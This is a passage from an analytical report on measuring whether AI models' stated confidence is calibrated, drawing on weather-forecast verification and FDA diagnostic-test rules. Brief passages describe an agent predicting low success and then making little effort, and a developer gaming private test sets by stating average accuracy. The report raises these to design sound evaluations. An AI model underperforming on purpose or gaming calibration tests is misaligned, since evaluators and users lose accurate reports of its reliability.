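### Scoring rules, resolution and hidden questions

The usual remedy is a proper scoring rule, which gives a forecaster its best expected score when it reports its true probability. The Brier score is an example, and the Winkler score is a similar rule for ranges. Under both, a model that can separate likely answers from unlikely ones can expect a better score for doing so than for stating the average.

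A Brier score depends heavily on accuracy as well as calibration. A model that gets 95% of questions right and always states 100% confidence has a Brier score of 0.05. A perfectly calibrated model that gets 70% right and always states 70% confidence has a score of 0.21. The first model is the better source of answers, but it gives users no warning of which answers may be wrong, and its good score does not reveal this. Brier scores from different tests are also hard to compare, because base uncertainty varies with the share of questions models get right and is highest when that share is half.

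Publishing reliability and resolution beside the Brier score would separate these effects, but both measures are biased in small samples. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right and assigns each of ten confidence levels to ten questions at random. Accuracy will vary between the groups by chance, giving an apparent resolution of about 0.019 on average. That is nearly twice the genuine resolution of model A in the opening example of two models with equal accuracy. The overall Brier score does not have this bias, because the random labels also increase the reliability penalty. A developer that reported only resolution could still present chance variation as an ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

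Keeping test questions private guards against developers training their models on them. Artificial Analysis publishes some AA-Omniscience questions and keeps others private. Across 86 models, net scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average, so there is no sign that models had widely memorised the public questions. HLE also has a private set, but Scale Labs reports no results for it.

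Keeping test questions secret does less to prevent a model from stating its average accuracy as its confidence on every question. If the public and private questions are equally difficult, a developer can measure the model's accuracy on the public set and have it state that figure on the private one. An evaluator could counter this by changing the mix of easy and hard questions without notice. A model that always stated 46% confidence would then be 24 points off on a set where it got 70% right. Publishing results by subject would also help, since a single confidence figure can match the overall average but not a dozen different subject averages.

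Some adjustments of this kind are legitimate. Rafe and Das improved Jev's probabilities by correcting them against human labels, and anyone using the system on similar reports would benefit. The same correction could worsen calibration on other kinds of documents. A tester can check for this by fitting the correction on one set of questions and measuring calibration on a set from a different source.

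### Long answers and agents' tasks

HLE, AA-Omniscience and FermiEval all use questions with short answers. A long answer may contain dozens of claims, so a standard would have to specify whether a probability refers to one claim or to the whole answer. Suppose a report contains 30 factual claims, each with a 98% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole report is correct is 0.98<sup>30</sup>, or about 55%. If the errors all stem from one misunderstanding, it could be as high as 98%. A model could therefore be perfectly calibrated on single claims and still mislead a user who wants to know whether the report is safe to send.

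One possible unit for measuring confidence is the whole task, as in an existing test of legal work. Artificial Analysis gives agents 120 private tasks from the legal AI company Harvey, such as writing memos from case documents. One judge model lists statements that may contradict or go beyond the documents, and another re-examines each of them. A single material hallucination reduces the score for the task to zero. When an agent submits its work, an evaluator could ask it for the probability that the work contains no material hallucination, and compare this with the judges' finding.

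The agent currently cannot express partial doubt. It can submit its work or use a tool to give up, but its instructions allow it to give up only if the task is impossible, not "to escape difficulty". An agent that follows these instructions will submit work it estimates is probably wrong, so the number of tasks it abandons is a poor measure of how well it can identify its limits.

In another of the firm's tests, agents answer 80 questions about data, and a question counts only if the agent answers it correctly on all five attempts. This measures reliability, not calibration. An agent with a 60% chance of answering each question correctly would pass only about 8% of them (0.6<sup>5</sup>), but it would be perfectly calibrated if it predicted a 60% chance of success each time.

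The timing of the prediction matters because an agent can influence the outcome. If it predicts a 10% chance of success and then makes little effort, the prediction will probably come true. An evaluator can reduce this problem by scoring success as well as calibration, or by asking for the probability only after the agent has finished. A probability given afterward is more useful for deciding whether to check the work, while one given beforehand helps in deciding whether to delegate it.

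Tests of agents are also small, because each task is expensive to write and run. On 120 tasks with ten equally filled bins, even a perfectly calibrated agent would have an ECE of about 0.09 on average, so ECE could reveal only gross overconfidence. Comparing the average predicted success with the actual success rate needs no bins, and its error bar on 120 tasks is at most about 9 points. An agent with an average predicted success of 90% and an actual success rate of 60% would clearly fail that check.

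## Weather forecasting and the verification of probabilities

Meteorologists faced many of these measurement problems long before anyone tested a language model. In the spring of 1884 J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, issued experimental tornado forecasts twice a day for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. In each forecast he rated conditions as either "favorable" or "unfavorable" for tornadoes. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) presents the results in one table.

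| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6%. Two months after Finley published his results, G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal that someone who never forecast a tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time. AI companies face the same problem when they measure how accurately a filter detects rare misuse. If one conversation in 1,000 is an attempt at misuse, a filter that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate.

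### Three ways to score the same forecasts

Gilbert's remedy was to take out the hits that luck would produce. Finley forecast a tornado 100 times, and tornadoes occurred in 51 of the 2,803 cases, so random forecasts would have scored about 100 × 51/2,803, or 1.8 hits. Gilbert subtracted these from the 28 hits and from the 123 cases in which Finley forecast a tornado, one occurred, or both:

$$\frac{28 - 1.8}{123 - 1.8} = 0.216.$$

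The philosopher C. S. Peirce took the share of tornadoes that Finley caught and subtracted the share of tornado-free cases in which he raised a false alarm:

$$\frac{28}{51} - \frac{72}{2752} = 0.523.$$

Early in 1885 the mathematician M. H. Doolittle proposed a third measure, on which Finley's forecasts scored 0.142. On all three measures a perfect forecaster scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0, yet Finley's scores range from 0.14 to 0.52.

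Finley's forecasts did contain information, since a tornado followed 28% of his favorable forecasts but only 0.9% of his unfavorable ones. The table below shows the Brier scores he would have received for several ways of turning his forecasts into probabilities.

| Stated probability of a tornado | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| 100% if favorable, 0% if unfavorable | 0.0339 |
| 0% every time | 0.0182 |
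| 1.8%, the average frequency, every time | 0.0179 |
| 28% if favorable, 0.9% if unfavorable | 0.0153 |

Finley's forecasts score worse than never forecasting a tornado when treated as certainties, but better than every constant forecast when treated as calibrated probabilities. The score for the calibrated probabilities is about 14% lower than the score for always forecasting the average frequency, and with more decimals the improvement equals Doolittle's 0.142. Finley could not have known the 28% and 0.9% probabilities in advance, but he could have estimated them from earlier seasons.

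He also had trouble finding out whether tornadoes had occurred. He wrote that his network of more than 800 reporting stations could not cover the districts and that its reports were incomplete. An unreported tornado counted as a false alarm if he had forecast it, and as a correct forecast of no tornado if he had not.

### Brier's cure for hedging

The Brier score was meant to ensure that forecasters could do no better than state the probability they believed. Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, pointed out in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) that it is often easier to work out which forecast would score well than to analyse the weather, which may tempt a forecaster to forecast something other than what he expects.

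Brier's example has ten forecasts, with rain on three occasions. He added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his figures are twice as large as modern ones. In modern terms the forecaster scored 0.095. Someone who stated 30% every time would have scored 0.21, and someone who used a long-run average of 20% would have scored 0.22. A forecaster therefore scores slightly better for recognising a wetter spell than usual, even without telling the wet days from the dry ones.

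Brier also compared probabilities with outcomes for 85 experimental forecasts, as in a reliability diagram. It rained half the time when the stated chance of rain was at least 80%, and 7% of the time when the stated chance was below 20%. The forecasts separated wet cases from dry ones but greatly overstated the chance of rain, and Brier advised the forecaster to adjust the scale. Some colleagues objected to the new score, and Brier attributed most of the criticism to misunderstanding or to their disillusionment at how rarely they could forecast rain with confidence.

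### Rain probabilities for the public

A few local offices published numerical probabilities before there was a national programme. The Weather Bureau's office in Roswell, New Mexico, issued them for the Pecos Valley as early as 1920. *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts* (Winkler and Murphy, 1975) mentions others in Hartford and at several Weather Bureau offices before 1965. Forecasters who used words instead did not agree on what the words meant. Some used "chance" for a probability of about 50%, others for one below 20%. Readers of AI risk reports have the same difficulty interpreting "unlikely" and "very low".

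In 1965 the Weather Bureau, later the National Weather Service, began including rain probabilities in its public forecasts across the country. Some forecasters and members of the public resisted at first. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded from American programmes that weather forecasters could give reliable probabilities. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, reported that Murphy and Winkler's sample of National Weather Service forecasts had a skill score of about 31%, meaning that the Brier score was about 31% lower than if the forecasters had stated the average frequency of rain every time. The skill score combines calibration and resolution, so it does not show how close the probabilities were to the observed frequencies.

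The service also published assessments of its own forecasts. In *National Weather Service Public Forecast Verification Summary*, Cooley, Zbar and colleagues reported gradual improvements in temperature and precipitation forecasts between April 1973 and March 1978.

### Who has to verify forecasts

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), a United Nations agency, sets international rules on verification. Its technical regulations specify standard verification scores for the centres that run global forecast models, and the centres exchange their results. The WMO's members are states and territories. Its convention requires them to do their utmost to carry out its decisions, although a member can notify the organisation that it finds a technical requirement impracticable and give its reasons. Private forecasting companies are not members, so the regulations do not bind them directly. Weather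 forecasting is therefore good evidence that routine verification is feasible, but not a precedent for imposing it on companies.

Much of the rest is guidance. The World Meteorological Organization's *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research* lists suitable methods for each kind of forecast, from a yes-or-no forecast of fog to the track of a hurricane. It also presents Murphy's three meanings of a "good" forecast. A forecast has consistency if it matches the forecaster's own judgement, quality if it matches the weather, and value if it helps someone make a decision. Another guide, from the Australian research centre CAWCR, describes confidence intervals as the usual way to handle uncertainty in verification scores, and warns that pooling different kinds of cases can hide variation between them.

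The US National Hurricane Center (2026) maintains a public database of the errors in its official Atlantic forecasts since 1970 and publishes a verification report every year. *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi and Martinez, 2025) covers 347 Atlantic forecasts from 2024 and reports record accuracy for storm tracks at every forecast time. For 2025, the center assessed its forecasts of track, intensity, wind radii and storm formation, as well as its watches and warnings.

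A fixed annual report makes it harder to mention only the successes. In US Harbors' *2025 Atlantic hurricane season marked by striking contrasts* (2025), Neil Jacobs, who heads the agency that oversees the centre, said that the centre had performed "exceedingly well" in forecasting rapid intensification for some of the more impactful storms. According to CIRA's *New Publication* (2026), a summary of the season's verification report, the centre's Atlantic track forecasts beat their recent average at all lead times, but its intensity forecasts suffered because of rapid intensification. Both accounts may be accurate, because Jacobs was describing only some storms and the verification report covers them all.

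### A cone sized from past errors

The National Hurricane Center uses its past forecast errors to draw the cone that shows a storm's probable track on its hurricane maps. For each forecast time, such as 12, 24 or 36 hours ahead, it draws a circle around the forecast position of the storm's centre, large enough to contain two-thirds of its official forecast errors from the previous five years. The cone is the area the circles sweep out. For 2026 the agency used errors from 2021 to 2025, and the Atlantic cone was about 4 to 8% smaller than in 2025.

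A hurricane's centre should therefore leave the cone about a third of the time. Robbie Berg of the National Hurricane Center recalls in PreventionWeb's *Check out brand new hurricane cone uncertainty graphics arriving season* that people were still surprised when this happened. The article also explains that the cone's width depends only on past forecast errors, not on how predictable a particular storm is. Epstein and colleagues' corrected ranges have the same limitation.

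During the 2026 season the centre also issued an experimental cone, which replaces the circles with ellipses so that it can show different-sized errors in a storm's speed and direction. Rhome (2026), in *Soliciting Comments on the Experimental Tropical Cyclone Track and Error Cone Graphics*, explains that the new cone uses the 90th percentile of past errors. Storms should leave this cone less often, but it will usually cover more coastline. If errors followed the same bell curve in every direction, a circle holding 90% of them would be about 45% wider than one holding two-thirds. Neither level is more correct. The centre publishes the level it has chosen and asked for public comments on the change until 30 November. If an AI developer published a range without its intended coverage, readers could not interpret or check it.

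### The Weather Channel's wet bias

The Weather Channel, a private company, averaged more than 20 million website users a month when Bickel and Kim studied its forecasts. The forecasts were not archived, so Bickel and Kim recorded them every day from November 2004 to January 2006. They then compared 169,163 rain probabilities for 42 places with public weather records.

Same-day rain probabilities from 40% to 90% were well calibrated, but the low ones were not. The company gave a same-day probability of 20% on 4,930 occasions, and it rained on only 5.5% of them. Its same-day forecasts averaged 23%, but it rained 18% of the time. This gap was larger in the warm half of the year. The forecasts covered ten lead times, from the same day to nine days ahead, and the average forecast was too high at nine of them.

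This bias has a well-known commercial explanation. Curry (2012), in *The weatherman is not a moron*, quotes a *New York Times* article in which Nate Silver writes that viewers do not mind when forecast rain fails to arrive but blame the forecaster when unexpected rain ruins a picnic. Silver quoted Bruce Rose, a former vice president of the company, as saying that a forecast with "zero bias" would cause trouble.

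Bickel and Kim suggest a technical cause instead. The company's forecasters edited the description of the weather rather than the probability, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and software then adjusted the probability to fit. Any figure below 30% counted as a dry forecast, and the software appeared to treat all dry forecasts as nearly equivalent. Bickel and Kim also learned about this process from Bruce Rose. The data show the bias but do not establish the motive. The two explanations are compatible, since a company has less reason to fix a faulty tool if its errors please customers.

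Later results fit the picnic explanation less well. *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) examined almost 13 million forecasts from the National Weather Service, The Weather Channel and a smaller company, CustomWeather. The table shows the first two providers' results for October to March.

| Provider and lead time | Average forecast | Frequency of rain | Skill score |
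|---|---|---|---|
| National Weather Service, 1 day | 20.1% | 21.8% | 47% |
| The Weather Channel, 1 day | 24.8% | 21.6% | 42% |
| National Weather Service, 3 days | 16.8% | 21.8% | 33% |
| The Weather Channel, 3 days | 19.6% | 21.6% | 27% |

The Weather Channel still overstated the chance of rain for the next day, but on average it understated the chance for three to seven days ahead. A company that wanted to keep people from being caught in unexpected rain would have no obvious reason to understate it.

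The public service was not well calibrated either. Its forecasts were too low on average, although this may be partly because Bickel and colleagues treated missing figures as 0%. They did so because the service did not display probabilities of 0% and rarely displayed 10%. The service still had the higher skill score. Differences in forecast windows favoured it in some regions, but it also scored higher in the Northeast, where the windows were the same.

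The Weather Channel's deliberate avoidance of 50% is better evidence that presentation affected the forecasts. The company believed that users would read 50% as an admission of ignorance. But in places where it rains about 22% of the time, a 50% forecast means that rain is more than twice as likely as usual. The policy made the forecasts worse. They also lacked consistency, in Murphy's terms, because a forecaster who thought the chance was 50% had to publish a different number. An AI developer could be tempted to adopt a similar policy if customers dislike a model that often answers "about 50%".

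CustomWeather's forecasts for seven or more days ahead did worse than giving the average frequency of rain every time. When the researchers told the company's founder about the odd pattern in the forecasts, he replied that the method "obviously needs improvement". The company had no duty to disclose, but outsiders could find the fault and get an explanation because the forecasts were on public websites and official stations had recorded the rain.

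### How meteorologists verify AI weather models

AI weather models go through much the same checks as traditional ones. Traditional models calculate the weather from the laws of physics, while AI models learn patterns from past data. Google DeepMind introduced its hurricane model in June 2025, after training it on historical weather data and 45 years of storm records. Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025) gives preliminary results from James Franklin, a retired chief forecaster at the National Hurricane Center. In his analysis, the model was the season's best for track and intensity in both the Atlantic and the Pacific.

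According to Jacobs, 2025 was also the first year the centre's forecasters used guidance from AI models. In its annual report, the centre evaluates the models available to its forecasters alongside its own official forecasts. The Met Office's *Tropical cyclone verification northern hemisphere 2025* likewise evaluates the British service's global model, although the Met Office is also that model's developer.

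Unlike most tests of language models, a live hurricane season rules out memorised answers, because DeepMind could not have trained its model on storms that had not yet formed. Franklin could also judge the forecasts without knowing how the model produced them, by comparing them with the storms' actual positions and strengths.

However, the number of independent cases is small. The Atlantic had 13 named storms in 2025, and forecasts issued a few hours apart for the same storm tend to share errors. Ranking first over one season is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the forecasts were independent. It also does not show that the model is calibrated, because the ranking compares average errors in position and wind speed. A model could have the smallest errors and still give ranges that are far too narrow. To check calibration, a verifier would need to count how often storms stayed inside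 the model's ranges, as the hurricane centre can do with its cone.

### Which AI uses resemble weather forecasts

Rain forecasts are easy to verify because the event is defined, the outcome is known within days, and similar cases recur. Some uses of frontier models have all of these features, while others have few or none.

| Question for a model or its developer | Clear outcome? | When is it known? | Do cases recur? |
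|---|---|---|---|
| Will this code pass its tests? | Yes | Within minutes | Constantly |
| Does this police report mention ice on the road? | Usually, if people label a sample | Days | By the thousand |
| Is this report free of material errors? | Only with an agreed judge | Hours to weeks | Often, on different subjects |
| Is this medical or legal advice sound? | Often disputed | Months or years, if ever | Often, but circumstances differ |
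| Could this model help someone build a weapon? | Hard to define | Perhaps never | About once per model |

For the first two questions, a developer could keep a calibration record much like a weather service's. The third question is harder because someone has to decide which errors are material. A user who follows legal advice may learn years later that it was wrong, and has no reason to tell the developer. A good outcome may also have had little to do with the advice.

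Weather services also have a record of what happened that doesn't depend on the forecast, such as rain gauge readings. AI developers mostly lack such a record. A developer can store a model's answers, but often only the customer finds out whether they were right. Conversations are usually private, so outsiders cannot collect them the way Bickel and Kim collected forecasts from a website. Evaluators can ask the model their own questions instead, but these may differ from what customers ask.

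A forecast of rain does not affect whether it rains, but a model's stated confidence can affect whether the final work is correct. A user who sees 60% may check the answer and correct it before relying on it. An evaluator would therefore have to compare the stated confidence with whether the model's original answer was correct. If the evaluator looked only at the finished work, the model could seem underconfident because its low confidence had prompted users to fix its mistakes.

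Frequent releases also make it harder to build a long record of a model's errors. The hurricane centre can use five years of errors because its methods change gradually, whereas a language model may have a successor within months. For common tasks, the volume of use makes up for much of this. A developer can run thousands of coding tasks in a day, while Finley needed a spring to make 100 tornado forecasts. For rare tasks, a model may be obsolete before its record is long enough to be useful.

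Risk judgements about catastrophes are the least like weather forecasts because there are so few events to check them against, whereas Finley's three months of forecasts could be checked against 51 tornadoes. Suppose that ten developers each state every year that their models have a 1% chance of causing a certain disaster, while the true chance is 3%. If the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no disaster in $n$ such statements is $0.97^n$. After five years, or 50 statements, there would still be a 22% chance that no disaster had occurred, even though the developers had understated the risk by a factor of three. That chance would take nearly ten years to fall to 5%.

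Developers can still forecast smaller events that bear on the risk. They could state the probability that outside testers will defeat a safeguard within 90 days, or that the next model will cross a particular test threshold. OpenAI has already compared simulated rates of misbehaviour with the rates in real conversations, which is close to what a weather service does. Outsiders could score such forecasts within months. A good record would be some evidence of sound judgement, but forecasters who do well on frequent events may be badly wrong about a disaster that has never happened.

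## Approval of diagnostic tests by the FDA

American law generally requires the maker of a new kind of diagnostic test to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) how well the test works before selling it. The maker must also put performance information in the labelling, which legally includes the manuals and other documents that accompany the product. By contrast, the international rules on forecast verification do not bind private weather companies.

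### What the law requires and what the FDA recommends

The general labelling rule for in vitro diagnostics, which test samples such as blood, is section 809.10 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR 809.10). The FDA says it requires makers to disclose basic facts about a test, including its intended use, limitations and performance. Paragraph (b)(12) covers performance characteristics such as accuracy and precision, but the FDA notes makers must include these only "as appropriate". The paragraph does not mention confidence intervals.

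The advice to report intervals comes from the FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007). In FDA guidance, "should" means a recommendation, not a requirement, so a maker can use another method that satisfies the law. Most makers still have good reason to follow the advice, because the FDA also reviews their applications.

The FDA requires confidence intervals for some products. *Subpart B—Diagnostic Devices*, in the government's online regulations (eCFR), includes a rule for software that diagnoses eye disease from images of the retina. The maker must calculate a confidence interval for every performance metric and print intervals in the labelling. It also may not treat several samples from one patient as independent without justification. Miller raised the same problem about test questions that share a passage.

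| Text | Binding? | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 21 CFR 809.10(b)(12), tests on samples | Yes | Performance characteristics "as appropriate" |
| 21 CFR 886.1100, retinal software | Yes | An interval for every metric, and intervals in the labelling |
| 2007 statistical guidance | No | 95% intervals for measures of accuracy or agreement |
| 2025 draft guidance on AI devices | No | Intervals for all performance estimates, and calibration analysis for some devices |

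### Counts, intervals and missing cases

Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. In the FDA's worked example, 51 of 220 people have the condition. The test flags 44 of them, a sensitivity of 86.3% (95% interval 74.3% to 93.2%), and clears 168 of the other 169, a specificity of 99.4% (95% interval 96.7% to 99.9%). The FDA recommends printing the fraction beside each percentage so readers can see how many cases it is based on.

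The simple error bar formula would put the upper end of that second interval at 100.6%, which is impossible. The FDA's example uses a "score" interval, which stays between 0% and 100% and keeps some width even when every result is the same. For the 129 scenarios in which Opus 5 resisted every attack, a score interval for the rate of successful attacks would run from 0% to 2.9%. A disclosure rule could prevent misleading zero-width error bars by naming a method like this one.

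The FDA also recommends that test makers report how many people in a study they planned to test, tested, analysed and left out. It warns against discarding unclear results. One option is to calculate performance twice, counting unclear results first as positive and then as negative. OpenAI similarly counted refusals both ways when it scored GPT-5.4 Thinking's biology test, whereas Meta removes refusals before scoring.

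The choice of patients can also bias a study. A study of only healthy and severely ill people leaves out the difficult cases in between, so the test looks better than it is. Humanity's Last Exam has the opposite bias, because its deliberately hard questions make models look worse than they are.

### When there is no reference standard

Sensitivity and specificity require a reference standard, which is the best available way to establish whether someone has the condition. If a maker can only compare its test with another imperfect test, the FDA wants it to call the results "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement". The arithmetic is the same, but the names are different so that readers don't mistake agreement for accuracy. As the FDA puts it, "Two tests could agree and both be wrong." A new test that is better than the old one will also disagree with it, and could therefore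 look worse.

Tests of language models often have a similar problem. In Anthropic's behavioural audits, a judge model rates how badly another model behaved, with no reference standard to check against. In the FDA's terminology, the score measures the judge's assessment, and a judge with the same blind spots as the tested model would miss its errors. Developers can measure a judge's accuracy by having people grade a sample of the same transcripts. Humanity's Last Exam also uses a model to mark answers, but that model compares them with a key written by experts, which serves as the reference standard.

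The choice of sample matters. Makers of medical tests have sometimes rechecked only the cases where two tests disagreed, a practice called discrepant resolution, and the FDA advises against using the revised results. Suppose a judge model marks 850 of 1,000 answers correct, but 70 of those are wrong, and 20 of the 150 it marks wrong are right. The true accuracy is 80%, but the judge's figure is 85%. If the developer has people recheck only the answers marked wrong, they will find the 20 and raise the score to 87%. This moves the score further from the truth because nobody has checked the other 850 for errors. Rechecking a random sample of those as well would show that about 8% of them are wrong.

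### The IDx-DR trial

IDx-DR is software that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage from diabetes that can cause blindness. In April 2018 it became the first AI system that the FDA authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician also interpreting the image. It went through the De Novo process, which is for devices with no equivalent on the market.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the study behind the decision. Ten primary care practices enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. Staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. For the reference standard, certified photographers took more extensive images, and three expert readers graded them by majority vote without seeing the software's results.

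IDx paid for the study, whose lead author was affiliated with the company. To limit the company's influence, a contractor locked the software before the study began and withheld the images and results from IDx until the data were final. Developers of frontier models could use a similar arrangement for their most important tests.

The analysis covered 819 people, 198 of whom had more than mild retinopathy. The software found 173 of the 198 and cleared 556 of the other 621. Partway through, the study began recruiting people with high blood sugar to find enough cases, so the statisticians also calculated results that adjusted for this.

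| | Observed | Main estimate | 95% interval | Target | Level the trial had to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 87.4% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% | 85% | 75% |
| Specificity | 89.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% | 82.5% | 77.5% |

Both main estimates exceeded the targets the investigators had fixed in advance, but the interval for sensitivity extends below its 85% target. A system with a true sensitivity of exactly 85% would find at least 173 of 198 cases about one time in five. The results passed the formal test, which required only that they rule out a sensitivity of 75% or less. A reader who saw "87.2%, target 85%" without the interval would probably think the evidence was stronger than it was.

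The software also abstained on 33 people whom the experts had graded, because it could not get usable pictures from them. Ten of them had the disease. The sensitivity figure excludes those ten, and counting them as misses would lower it to 173 of 208, or 83%. Leaving them out is reasonable here because the study reported the abstentions separately and the instructions tell doctors to retest or refer anyone without a result. A language model's "I don't know" has no such standard follow-up.

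Abràmoff and colleagues counted 40 other people who lacked a usable expert grading. They calculated that if the software had been wrong about all of them, sensitivity would have fallen to 80.7%, still above 75%. *IDx-DR*, the consultancy Innolitics' copy of the FDA's decision summary, gives the number of people as 40 in one place and 35 in another. Outsiders can notice this discrepancy only because the documents account for everyone who took part.

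### The same test in a different population

A patient with a positive result wants to know the chance of actually having the disease. This is the positive predictive value. With sensitivity $Se$, specificity $Sp$ and prevalence $p$, the share of people tested who have the disease, it is

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{Se \times p}{Se \times p + (1-Sp)(1-p)}.$$

In the trial, 173 of the 238 people (72.7%) with a positive result had the disease. The table below uses the adjusted sensitivity and specificity to show what would happen to 1,000 people in different populations.

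| Prevalence | Correct positives | False positives | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24%, about the same as in the trial | 209 | 71 | 75% |
| 10% | 87 | 84 | 51% |
| 2% | 17 | 91 | 16% |

At 2% prevalence, about five out of six positive results are false, even though the software is no worse at reading photographs. Most of the people tested are healthy, so even a small error rate among them produces more false positives than true positives.

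If the software attached a confidence of 75% to every positive result, it would be well calibrated in a population like the trial's but would overstate the chance of disease by 59 percentage points where prevalence is 2%. A language model's calibration can change in the same way. A model that is well calibrated on questions where most of the plausible answers are true may be badly overconfident when users ask about rare diseases or unlikely faults in their code. A calibration figure therefore needs a description of the questions used to measure it.

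Sensitivity and specificity do not depend on prevalence in this formula, but they can still change with the setting. An almost identical version of the software had a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset, ten percentage points higher than in the trial. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the trial's less experienced photographers and less selective recruitment. They also point to its stricter reference standard, which used images covering more than twice as much of the retina. Some of the drop may therefore reflect the better standard rather than worse performance by the software.

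### The draft guidance on AI devices

In January 2025 the FDA published a draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, that applies these ideas to AI more generally. It recommends that a device's labelling include confidence intervals for all performance estimates, along with results for important groups of patients. Under the draft, devices that predict a patient's future health "may need" a calibration analysis, among other methods. This calibration recommendation is for specific medical predictions, and separate federal rules cover prediction software in hospital record systems.

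The draft also recommends studies of repeatability, meaning whether a device gives the same result when someone repeats the measurement. IDx had done this by photographing 24 people ten times each. The outputs agreed 99.6% of the time. This figure measures consistency, not accuracy, and IDx reported it separately from the confidence interval for accuracy. SecureBio's error bar of 0.3 points from repeated runs of its virology test probably also measured consistency.

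One appendix contains a sample model card, and another shows a completed one. The basic format covers the model's intended use and users and the evidence that the device is safe and effective. The FDA suggests this format for labelling and public summaries but does not require it. The agency also recommends that public summaries describe the "statistical confidence level of predictions", where applicable. That phrase could refer to the confidence attached to each prediction or to the error bar on a test score, so two makers could report different things and both appear to comply.

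*FDA Unveils Draft Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Werner, 2025) reports that public comments on the draft closed in April 2025. Innolitics still calls the document a draft in its advice to device makers. Even a final version would consist mainly of recommendations.

### What the public summaries leave out

Most AI devices reach the American market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The maker can publish a summary of the evidence. A lawyer who searched these summaries for terms related to accuracy explains on LexBlog that the regulation requires no particular performance metric, so many companies give none and simply state that the product is safe and effective. A search for terms is weaker evidence than a full audit, since the word "sensitivity" can appear in a summary that doesn't describe who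 took part in the study.

Even a summary with good performance figures can have gaps. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*, the consultancy's entry for a later version of the retinal software, gives sensitivity and specificity with their intervals, but its column for the development data reads "Not provided in the document." The rule for retinal software names the metrics and intervals it requires, whereas the general rule for 510(k) summaries lets the company choose. A disclosure rule for frontier models would probably have the same gaps if it required only "appropriate" information about uncertainty.

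### Generative AI and intended use

*FDA Issues Draft Guidance for Development of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Cardiac Interventions Today, 2025) reported that the FDA, when it released the draft, asked the public whether the recommendations dealt adequately with emerging technology such as generative AI. The first difficulty is defining the product's intended use. IDx-DR is used to answer one question about one group of people, with one model of camera, and its labelling warns doctors not to use it to look for glaucoma. A chatbot that can discuss a retinal photograph can also discuss unrelated subjects, such as tax returns, and its developer cannot list every population in which people will use it.

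The FDA's authority depends on whether a product meets the legal definition of a medical device. The agency also often chooses not to enforce its requirements for software that supports general wellness, such as apps for logging weight or remembering medication (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2025). A company selling a general-purpose model may make no medical claims for it, so an unregulated chatbot could give health advice similar to that of a regulated device.

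A fixed use also makes competing products easier to compare. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) tested a rival to IDx-DR for the same condition in three studies with more than 1,200 patients. A disclosure rule for frontier models could require developers to report calibration results for a few common uses, such as answering factual questions or writing code, and to state which important uses they had not tested. This would give users less assurance than a medical label, but more than a single average calibration score.

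The draft also recommends testing a device and its user together when a person makes the final decision. Makers of software for medical images often compare how well doctors perform with and without it. A calibration figure cannot show how well people perform with a model, because even if the model's stated confidence is accurate, users might ignore it or trust every answer equally.

### A gatekeeper and a locked product

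FDA reviewers can ask a maker for more information and can keep a product off the market. In the IDx-DR trial, they advised on the endpoints and statistical tests before seeing the results. A requirement to publish calibration figures would have no comparable effect unless somebody reviewed them. The FDA's experience is good evidence that companies can report intervals for a defined task, but weaker evidence that publication alone would improve their products or conclusions.

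Frequent updates are a more practical obstacle. Recruitment for the IDx-DR trial took about seven months, and authorisation came about nine months later. Version 2.3 went through another FDA review in 2022. Its maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, reused data from the original trial and reported a sensitivity of 87.7% and a specificity of 90.1%. This avoided a new study, but a test set becomes less convincing with repeated use because developers may adjust later versions to suit it. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a new study the company ran at eight practices for a version with a cheaper handheld camera. Recruitment alone took from March to November 2023.

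A developer that updates a language model every few weeks could not run a clinical trial for each version, but it could repeat a test of several thousand questions in a day or so. Clinical trials are slow mainly because researchers have to find patients and establish what is wrong with them.

Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the maker of an AI device can submit a plan describing the changes it intends to make. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without applying again each time. A disclosure rule could similarly have developers specify which tests they will repeat after an update and how large a change would require a new report.

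The trigger for a new report would have to allow for statistical error. Suppose two versions of a model each answer a separate set of 2,000 independent questions, and both have a true accuracy of 80%. The margin of error on the difference between their scores is about 2.5 points. If any drop of at least one point required a new report, about one update in five would trigger it by chance. Using the same questions for both versions would usually reduce these false alarms, but the developer would need to replace the questions from time to time.

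## The US model-card rule for clinical prediction software

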